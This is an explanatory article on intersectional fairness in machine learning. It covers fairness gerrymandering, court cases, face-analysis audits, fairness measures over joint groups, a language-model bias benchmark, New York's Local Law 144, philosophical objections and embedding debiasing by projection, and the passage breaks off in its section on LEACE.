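# Intersectional debiasing: joint groups compared with stacked and sequential treatment of protected attributes

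## How a system can be fair on each attribute and unfair to a combination

In algorithmic fairness research, intersectional debiasing is the attempt to reduce a machine-learning system's unequal treatment of people who share several characteristics, such as Black women. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which a system should not treat people unequally. A *marginal group* is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women. A *cell*, or joint group, is everyone who shares one value of each attribute, such as Black women.

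*Debiasing* is any change to a system's data, training, internal representations or outputs meant to shrink a difference between groups. Many methods work on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Whether a method has worked depends on the measure, and two are very common. *Demographic parity* (some papers write "statistical parity") holds when the system gives a favourable decision to the same share of every group, regardless of who deserves it. The *true positive rate* is the share of people deserving a favourable decision who get one. For example, a company that hires 30 of 40 qualified women has a true positive rate of 75% for women.

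Both measures need a list of groups to compare, and the result can depend entirely on that list.

### Four groups of 100 applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for jobs: 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. The employer's software selects every white man and every Black woman, and nobody else.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
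| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An auditor who compares men with women finds that the software selects 50% of each group. Comparing Black with white applicants gives the same result, so the software satisfies demographic parity on both attributes. Yet it selects either all or none of the applicants in each combination of race and gender.

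The pattern comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), where the classifier instead accepts Black men and white women. The term *fairness gerrymandering* alludes to drawing electoral districts that look fair but favour one party. The paper points out that checking true positive rates for each attribute does not reveal the unfairness either. If 50 people in each cell are qualified, the software picks the 50 white men out of 100 qualified men, so the true positive rate for men is 50%. It is also 50% for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants. By cell, it is again 100% for white men and Black women and 0% for Black men and white women.

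A little algebra explains why the averages miss it. Let g be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let r be +1 for white and −1 for Black applicants. The selection rate of a cell is then

1/2 + (1/2) × g × r.

For men, g is +1, so the second term is +1/2 for the white half and −1/2 for the Black half, which cancel when averaged. The same happens for every other marginal group. Neither gender nor race has an effect of its own here; only their product does. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, the part of a cell's average that the separate effects of the attributes don't account for.

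The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose the four cells are equal in size, every marginal rate is 50%, and white men are selected at rate p. White women and Black men must then be selected at rate 1 − p, and Black women at rate p. Any p between 0 and 1 passes the marginal audit, but the software treats the four cells alike only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6, white men and Black women are selected at 60% and the other two groups at 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points that does not show up in the marginal rates.

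Gerrymandering of the kind shown in the table can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues report similar violations when they apply standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which common fairness algorithms frequently met their targets for marginal groups but left substantial violations for intersectional ones. This second result is more worrying because those algorithms are meant to remove bias.

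### The case against General Motors

Courts faced this problem well before computer scientists did. In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis, where the union contract required the company to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. These hires brought the total to 155 of roughly 8,500 workers, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. When a recession came in January 1974, the company laid off everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

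The women argued that the "last hired, first fired" rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion. The district court would hear a claim of race discrimination or a claim of sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It concluded that there was no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It sent the race claim to be joined with another lawsuit against the company.

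So the court compared women, as one marginal group, with men. The women its reasoning relied on were white. Many of the plant's early female employees worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, and no Black woman worked there. White women's jobs filled the "women" column of the table, and the court never looked at the cell for Black women, which was almost empty.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used the case as the central example in an argument about discrimination law as a whole. (She writes that the company hired no Black women before 1964; the appeals court gives later dates, which make the exclusion longer.) She argued that courts had based the law of sex discrimination on what happens to white women and the law of race discrimination on what happens to Black men, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched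 one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several can cause an injury. Black women sometimes suffer what white women suffer, what Black men suffer, or both together. Sometimes, she wrote, they suffer discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Statistically, this last kind is an interaction, though Crenshaw's claim is about law and lived experience and does not depend on the statistics.

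The district court resisted because it feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That is a fair description of crossing attributes, and the worry has some substance, because each added attribute multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer people in each. Small cells can weaken statistical evidence, as in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another of Crenshaw's cases. The court ruled that a Black woman could not represent all women, so she could not use the company's overall figures on men and women and had to prove her case from the figures on Black women alone. The court then reasoned that promoting just two Black women would have brought them to their expected share of supervisors, and found no discriminatory impact.

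Not all judges agreed with the 1976 ruling. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the outcome only in part, for reasons the lower court had not addressed, and declined to endorse all of the lower court's reasoning. Crenshaw cites a 1980 decision, *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, that protected Black women under the statute.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied the comparison by cell to three commercial AI products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of another. So they assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a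 six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the types into three lighter and three darker ones. All four cells were large enough to be useful, ranging from 21% of the portraits (darker-skinned women) to 30% (lighter-skinned men).

The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
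| All darker-skinned | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures fit together only as the share of each group that the product labelled wrongly. That is how to read them here.)

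Unlike the hiring software, these products also fail the marginal audit. They do worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter. But the marginal rates don't show which combinations have the most errors. Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned men is 0.7%, its lowest for any combination of gender and skin tone, although one would guess from the top half of its column that it does badly on them.

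The cells also allow a rough check for interaction between gender and skin tone. Face++ has an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The rate is 5.2 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 0.1 points lower for darker-skinned men. If these two differences simply added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would be 5.9%, but it is 34.5%. The same calculation predicts 7.7% for Microsoft, where the actual rate is 20.8%, and 18.8% for IBM, where it is 34.7%. In all three products, a large part of the error for darker-skinned women is specific to the combination of gender and skin tone.

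Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could have produced the pattern, since the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, between 23.8% and 36.0%, and all of Microsoft's errors were on their portraits. The study does not establish that skin tone itself is the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not disclose.

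### Later audits of face analysis

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the same three companies' products in August 2018 and found that all three had released new versions. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Two companies that the original audit had not named did much worse. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and the rate for Kairos, a smaller vendor, was 6.60% overall but 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

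Other audits cover face recognition, which matches a face to a person and whose errors have graver consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false positives, meaning matches between two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's finding that false positive rates were higher for African American women in searches of one face against a whole database. Some algorithms did not have this gap, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate (NIST, 2019), so the gap is not inherent in the technology. NIST now routinely reports results by cell in *FRTE Demographics*, a running table last updated in March 2025. It gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across combinations of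 five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, alongside separate ratios for each attribute.

The clearest recent example is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. The figures below are the percentages of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the reference set, at one of the match thresholds tested (0.8).

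| False matches | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Black | 9.9 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| White | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| All | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The 5.5% rate for Black people as a group combines two very different rates. Black men had fewer false matches than the average person in the test, while Black women had nearly four times the average. Among Asian people, men had more false matches than women, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap between Black women and Black men is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even though the two groups had only 60 and 51 volunteers. A stricter threshold of 0.9 removed false matches for everybody, but it also reduced the share of searches that found the right person from 99.0% to 91.9%.

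The version tested was old, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

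### Three ways to treat several attributes

Before debiasing a system, someone must decide which groups to equalise, whereas an audit only has to report on the cells. Embeddings are a common place to intervene because bias there can spread to every system that uses them. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a well-known case in which researchers used word embeddings to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" and got "homemaker". That bias involves one attribute, gender. Bias involving two or more is harder to correct, as the hiring example suggests. A method that aims only at equal averages for men and women, and for Black and white people, would leave that table unchanged.

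Researchers have three main ways to debias an embedding for several attributes. *Stacked debiasing* uses a single projection, a linear map that removes chosen directions from the embedding, to equalise the marginal groups of all the attributes at once without forming cells. *Sequential debiasing* corrects for one attribute and then corrects the result for the next. *Joint debiasing* crosses the attributes to form every cell and equalises all the cells together.

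## Defining groups by crossing attributes

Crossing two attributes means pairing every value of one with every value of the other. The set of pairs is their Cartesian product, or product set. If gender has two values (woman, man) and race has three (Asian, Black, white), the product set contains 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, each defining one cell. A third attribute with two values, such as having a disability or not, doubles the number to 12. Each person belongs to exactly one cell but to several marginal groups, one for each attribute.

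In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) distinguish three families of groups that an auditor could check. They call marginal groups "independent" and cells "intersectional". Their "gerrymandering" groups are all those defined by fixing one or more attributes and leaving any others open, so they include the marginal groups and the cells.

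| Family | Gender (2 values) and race (3 values) | Four attributes with 2 values | Ten attributes with 2 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal groups | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Cells | 6 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Gerrymandering groups | 11 | 80 | 59,048 |

The four attributes give 80 gerrymandering groups because each attribute can take its first value, take its second value or be left open. That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, minus the one that leaves every attribute open and so describes the whole population. In general, p attributes with K values each produce pK marginal groups, K^p cells and (K + 1)^p − 1 gerrymandering groups.

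According to Kearns and colleagues, Facebook's hate speech policy used the largest family of groups, protecting any group that a combination of protected attributes could define. Black women therefore counted as their own group, alongside women and Black people.

### Measuring unfairness over cells

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example that works for all the main measures. It shows how many applicants a fictional university admits, by gender (A or B) and race (1 or 2).

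| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Gender B has the higher admission rate overall, but gender A has the higher rate within each race. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which the university admits less often.

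The simplest measure is the *worst-case gap*, the highest rate of any cell minus the lowest:

gap = max P(admitted | cell) − min P(admitted | cell).

In the example, the gap is 93.10% − 68.75%, or 24.4 percentage points. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Duong and Conrad compute the gap only over cells that occur in the data, because an empty cell has no rate.

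*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) also proposes dividing the lowest rate by the highest. This ratio can be compared with the 80% rule, a guideline in US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The university passes on gender (0.94) and on race (0.82), but fails on the cells that combine them (0.74).

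*Differential fairness*, the measure that Foulds and colleagues introduce, extends the 80% rule to cells and to every outcome, unfavourable ones included. A system has differential fairness ε if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells s and s′,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | s′) ≤ e^ε.

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two cells' rates across all outcomes. It is 0 when all cells have the same rates, and a larger ε means less fairness. For admissions, the largest ratio is 93.10 / 68.75 = 1.35, whose logarithm is 0.30. But the university rejects 31.25% of applicants in the worst-off cell and 6.90% in the best-off one, a ratio of 4.53, so ε = ln 4.53 = 1.511. The ratio is much larger for rejections because they are rarer, so the same gap in percentage points makes a larger ratio. When a cell has no rejections, the ratio becomes infinite, and Foulds and colleagues avoid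 this by adding a small constant to every count.

Kearns and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population and multiply the difference by the group's share of the population. Their measure, *subgroup fairness*, is the largest of these products:

γ = max |P(admitted) − P(admitted | group)| × P(group).

| Cell | Distance from the overall rate | Share of applicants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
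| Race 1, gender A | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.016 |
| Race 1, gender B | 0.064 | 0.386 | 0.025 |
| Race 2, gender A | 0.073 | 0.376 | 0.027 |
| Race 2, gender B | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.013 |

γ is 0.027 across the four cells and comes from the large cell with a 73% admission rate. The cell with the lowest rate contributes the least because it is small.

Foulds and colleagues object to this weighting by group size. In their illustration, a system gives a favourable decision to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its product is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the product falls to 0.007, although the system treats each member of the minority just as badly. Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because rates for small groups are hard to estimate, and the weighted measure carries over reliably from a sample to the population. This is a poor reason to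 count unfairness to a small group as less serious, though it does justify caution about the group's figures.

The measures also differ in whether a bound on the cells holds for larger groups. Foulds and colleagues prove that if a system has differential fairness ε over the cells, its ε is no larger over any marginal group or any other gerrymandering group. A larger group's rate is a weighted average of its cells' rates, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme cell. In the example, ε is 0.233 for gender and 0.867 for race, both below 1.511. The same reasoning applies to the worst-case gap but not to subgroup fairness, which gives a marginal group more weight than its cells because it is larger. In the example, γ is 0.041 for race, higher than for any cell. With four binary attributes, an auditor who uses differential fairness can therefore check only the 16 cells, while one who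 uses subgroup fairness has to check all 80 groups.

### Levelling down

A system can score better on most of these measures by treating the best-off cell worse, without helping anybody. Philosophers call this levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models by their true positive rates.

| | Worst-off cell | Best-off cell | Gap | Logarithm of the ratio |
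|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 0.18 |
| Model 2 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 0.38 |

Model 1 is fairer on both measures, yet both cells would be better off under model 2. (The last column is differential fairness in the form Maheshwari and colleagues use, which looks only at the chosen rate and not at its opposite.)

Crossing attributes makes levelling down harder to notice. With dozens of cells, the best-off and worst-off ones usually contain few people, so a model can get much worse for them while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Maheshwari and colleagues tested several popular debiasing methods on multiple datasets and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Many methods scored better on existing fairness measures by harming the best-off cell, and some also harmed the worst-off cell.

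Their answer is a measure that also counts how badly the worst-off cell does. If w is the rate of the worst-off cell and b that of the best-off, then

unfairness = α × (1 − w) + (1 − α) × [1 − (1 − b) / (1 − w)].

The first term is the worst-off cell's error rate, and the second compares the error rates of the two cells. The user picks α between 0 and 1, and a higher α puts more weight on the first term. Before weighting, the two terms are 0.50 and 0.20 for model 1, and 0.35 and 0.86 for model 2. Model 2 comes out as fairer only when α is above 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.75 when errors cost some groups more than others, or when data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable. At 0.75, model 1 scores 0.43 and model 2 scores 0.48, so model 1 still comes out as fairer even though it is worse for both cells. It is probably simpler to report the worst-off cell's error rate next to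 any measure of the gap.

### Deciding what to cross

All these calculations start from a list of attributes and their values, and the choice of values can matter as much as the choice of measure. Duong and Conrad use a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants with six races (one of them "Other"), two sexes and three age bands, which makes 36 cells. In their dataset of bank customers, job and marital status can each be "Unknown", so the product set includes a cell for people with both values unknown, who may have nothing in common except missing data.

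Broad categories can hide the unfairness that crossing is meant to reveal. Subramanian and colleagues use a dataset of tweets that divides authors into "white" and "other". A model could treat Black authors badly and Asian authors well, and the average for "other" would look normal. Crossing that category with gender, age and location does not help, because every resulting group still mixes Black and Asian authors.

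Age raises a similar problem because it is continuous. The same tweet dataset splits age at the median, and the defendants' age bands are under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. With those bands, a 46-year-old shares a cell with an 80-year-old but not with a 45-year-old. The definition of differential fairness also allows continuous attributes, replacing sums with integrals, but this requires modeling how the rate changes with age instead of counting people in bands. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list measures for continuous attributes as future work.

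Some people fit none of the categories. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) discusses nonbinary writer Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners. The operator must press a button for "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious either way. An auditor could compare false alarms by gender and race, but the data would record nonbinary passengers as men or women, so adding "nonbinary" to the product set would not help until someone collected that information.

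Crossing attributes can also create cells that nobody could belong to. In data about real people, these cells are empty. They cause more trouble in tests of language models, where researchers write the examples and can easily describe a person who could not exist.

### A benchmark for language models

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, had to exclude impossible combinations when they built a benchmark called ComFair. They took test items from existing benchmarks, most of which mention one attribute, and inserted one or more others. For example, "The female employee was promoted" might become "the older female employee was promoted". The inserted values come from three age groups, two genders and five racial or ethnic groups. GPT-5.2, a language model, made the insertions and then rejected any that were implausible, such as "the child female employee",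 or that changed more than the attribute. Two experts checked a random tenth of the remaining items and approved 93.5% of them. The benchmark has 479,066 altered items, each paired with its original.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on four tasks. In the recognition task, a model classifies a text as biased or not, and in the selection task it picks an answer from a list. In the other two, it continues a text or replies in a conversation, and GPT-5.2 rates the bias of the result from 0 to 100.

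Adding an attribute often changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. On recognition items about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.47. The score rose to 0.64 when the people in the text were described as Black and fell to 0.35 when they were described as white. Individual answers changed more than the overall score did. With "Black" added, about 34% of the model's correct answers became wrong and 44% of its wrong answers became right. Qwen3-8B scored 0.891 with or without the added race and changed no answers. This stability may not indicate robustness, because a model that called every text biased would show the same pattern.

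The clearest effect was in the continuation task. When the prompt contained a gender stereotype, adding "white" made the continuations more biased in all ten models, by 1 to 11 points. Human raters also found an increase in all ten. Adding "Black" increased bias in six models and reduced it in four, which changed the models' fairness ranking. Gemini 3 Flash moved from fifth-fairest to third, and Qwen3-235B from ninth to sixth. Someone choosing a model by its gender score alone could therefore choose a different one once race is added.

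The cause of the changes is less clear. Zhang and colleagues inserted "standing" into selection items for five models to see whether any extra word would have the same effect. The average F1 score changed by −0.008, compared with +0.102 for "Black". But in the main selection results, adding "Black" barely changed the same models' scores. GPT-5-mini gained 0.004 there and 0.201 in this check. The published scores also combine the items about women and men, so they can't separate an interaction from an ordinary effect of race. The items are artificial, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the results don't indicate how often such bias occurs in real use.

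### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish figures by combination of attributes. The law applies to software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

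The city's rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, require an *impact ratio* for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software gives scores, the share of the group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. Crossing two sexes with the seven racial and ethnic categories used in federal employment reports gives 14 cells. In the university example, the four cells would have impact ratios of 1.00, 0.93, 0.78 and 0.74.

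The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the people in the data, but must still report its size and selection rate and justify the omission. Among 700 applicants, this would apply to cells of 13 people or fewer. The exemption avoids publishing ratios that mostly reflect chance, but the smallest minorities, such as Pacific Islander men, will often have no ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one, though other discrimination laws still apply.

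The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one. The city had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a Comptroller's statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a serious weakness because the law depends on disclosure, and the city has nothing to check if an employer doesn't publish anything.

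The city agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation still listed the "significant enforcement gaps" among the main developments for employers. The law shows that a government can write crossed groups into a rule, but it has so far produced little evidence on whether the rule makes hiring fairer.

### Philosophical objections

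One of Kong's three objections to the idea that a system is fair when all cells have roughly equal rates is that it concentrates on people's attributes and overlooks the oppression behind the differences. Face-analysis software may fail on Black women because its training data contains few of them, which reflects who collects the data and whom technology companies hire. Defining smaller groups doesn't change any of these causes. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of AI fairness research, supports her description of the field. It finds that many papers equate intersectionality with fairness between subgroups, and that some discuss power at length but leave it out when choosing a measure.

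Foulds and colleagues are a partial exception. They demand equal outcomes because they think differences in measured merit often result from structural disadvantage. But their measure covers only rates, not their causes. That seems acceptable as long as nobody takes a good score as proof that the causes are gone.

Kong's best-known objection is a dilemma about where to stop crossing attributes. She imagines hiring software trained on a company's past employees. It favours Asian men who hold work visas and attended universities on the East Coast over Asian men who are US citizens and attended universities on the West Coast. She asks whether the second group should be protected or the pattern is a coincidence. If every attribute counts, thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion cells, most of them empty. Groups keep splitting until each person is a separate group, and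 equality between individuals no longer has anything to do with race or gender. But if researchers stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to protect, and Kong argues that an arbitrary choice is another form of fairness gerrymandering.

No system that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible set of people, because one such set consists of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only large groups that a reasonably simple rule over the protected attributes can define. Kong replies that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression at issue, so a size limit can exclude the people who most need protection.

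Others suggested to Kong that researchers could cross only the attributes that the law protects. This would keep the list short, but Kong points out that the law changes. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and researchers following this policy would have ignored both until the law protected them. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the same problem with ordinary survey categories. Six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations make 2,520 cells, and the paper finds no adequate moral justification for ignoring the intersections and considering only the broader groups.

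The dilemma shows that no list of groups is final. It is a much weaker argument against crossing attributes, because a list of marginal groups is also a choice, and a cruder one. Under the worst-case gap or differential fairness, adding an attribute to the product set never removes protection from the groups already covered. It does leave fewer people in each cell, which is a practical reason to stop at some point, though that point can differ from case to case. Gohar and Cheng, who share Kong's worry, want a broader range of stakeholders to help design the measures, so that groups are not chosen for computational convenience alone.

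Kong's remaining objection is that equal rates may not be fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which very few Black women have earned doctorates. Admitting a third of each group means ten white men and one Black woman, which keeps the field as it is. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two of the three Black women, or all of them. Many people would disagree, but acting on her view still requires groups defined by both race and gender, because a programme can't raise the admission rate of Black women, or check that it has done so, without treating them as a group. Kong calls equality between subgroups a step forward, but considers it fairness only in a weak sense. In the strong sense, she takes fairness to mean using algorithms to challenge oppression.

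Later philosophical work has paid more attention to evidence. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that small cells create a moral problem as well as a statistical one, since an auditor has to decide how to treat a group whose rate is uncertain. One of their counts reaches 2,592 groups, far too many for most datasets to fill. Like Foulds and colleagues, they object to giving small groups less weight. They also discuss a different standard, which counts a system as fair if every group gets enough, even if some get more. This would remove the incentive to level down, because making the best-off cell worse brings no other cell closer to having enough. Someone would still have to decide how much is enough, and an auditor would still need enough data on each cell to tell whether it has reached that level.

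## Removing one attribute from an embedding by projection

Methods that debias an embedding for combinations of attributes build on methods for a single attribute, and two dimensions are enough to explain those. Suppose a model represents each of four people by two numbers. The two women are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the two men are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). (Real embeddings often have 768 numbers or more. The four points follow an example that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues give in *LEACE* (2023).)

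The simplest way to remove gender takes three steps.

1. Compute the mean of each group. It is (0, 1) for the women and (0, −1) for the men.
2. Subtract one mean from the other. The difference is (0, 2), which points straight up.
3. Remove that direction from every embedding, which here means setting the second number to zero. In general, if w is the direction scaled to length 1, each embedding x becomes x − (x · w)w, where x · w measures how far x extends along w.

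The women and the men are now both at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so both groups have the mean (0, 0). Nobody could recover gender in this small example, because each woman shares her position with a man. In real data, usually only the means coincide.

A linear model scores a person by a weighted sum of the numbers in their embedding. A group's average score is the same weighted sum applied to the group's mean embedding, so groups with equal means get equal average scores, whatever the weights.

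### Fair PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens embeddings by keeping the few directions along which the data varies most. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, add the condition that the directions kept must not correlate with the protected attribute.

Their algorithm starts by coding the attribute as 1 or 0 and subtracting the average. With women as 1 and men as 0, the average is ½, so each woman gets ½ and each man −½. It then multiplies every embedding by its code and adds up the results:

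½(1, 2) + ½(−1, 0) − ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, −2) = (0, 2).

This vector always points along the difference between the group means. Next, the algorithm finds the vector's *null space*, the set of all directions at right angles to it. Here the null space is only the horizontal axis, but in a 768-dimensional embedding it would have 767 dimensions. Finally, ordinary PCA picks the best directions within the null space. If PCA keeps the whole null space, fair PCA removes exactly what the three steps above remove.

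The procedure takes about as long as standard PCA. Users can trade some fairness for accuracy by attaching a scaled-down copy of the standard PCA result. Kleindessner and colleagues also extend the method to several attributes by stacking the attributes' codes.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which takes its directions from classifiers instead of means. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the embeddings onto the null space of the classifier's weights, and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

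In the example, a classifier can separate the women from the men perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, which gives 1 for both women and −1 for both men. Removing that direction moves everyone onto a diagonal line, with the women at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the men at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The two groups' means still differ, and a second classifier can get three of the four people right. The second round therefore removes the diagonal as well, which moves everyone to (0, 0) and erases all other information along with gender.

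Longer embeddings can lose some dimensions and still be useful. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on word embeddings, using 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could tell male from female words with 100% accuracy before the projections and 49.3% after them. A small neural network, which can also use nonlinear patterns, still reached 85.0% afterwards.

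### One projection or many

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls the method that removes the difference between means *Mean Projection* and compares it with INLP on the same tasks. One projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to do the same. The small neural network recovered gender slightly less often after Mean Projection (81.6%) than after 35 rounds of INLP.

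Mean Projection also disturbed the embeddings less. For 40 random words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, against 43 for INLP.

INLP raised the correlation between the embeddings and human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection raised it only to 0.385. Most of INLP's improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions, not from removing gender. To test whether INLP's extra rounds had removed subtler traces of gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed Mean Projection with 34 projections in random directions, and the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Random projections alone gave 0.447.

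The comparison is closer when a classifier uses the debiased embeddings to predict people's occupations from their biographies. With embeddings from the language model BERT, INLP cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 64%, and Mean Projection cut it by 52%. With simple word counts, INLP cut the gap by 35% and Mean Projection by 99%. I would not infer that either method is generally fairer, but Mean Projection needs far fewer projections.

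### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

Mean Projection removes only one direction, but it can still change embeddings more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest linear change, in mean squared distance, that makes the embeddings' covariance with the attribute zero. When the attribute is group membership, zero covariance is equivalent to all groups having the same mean embedding.

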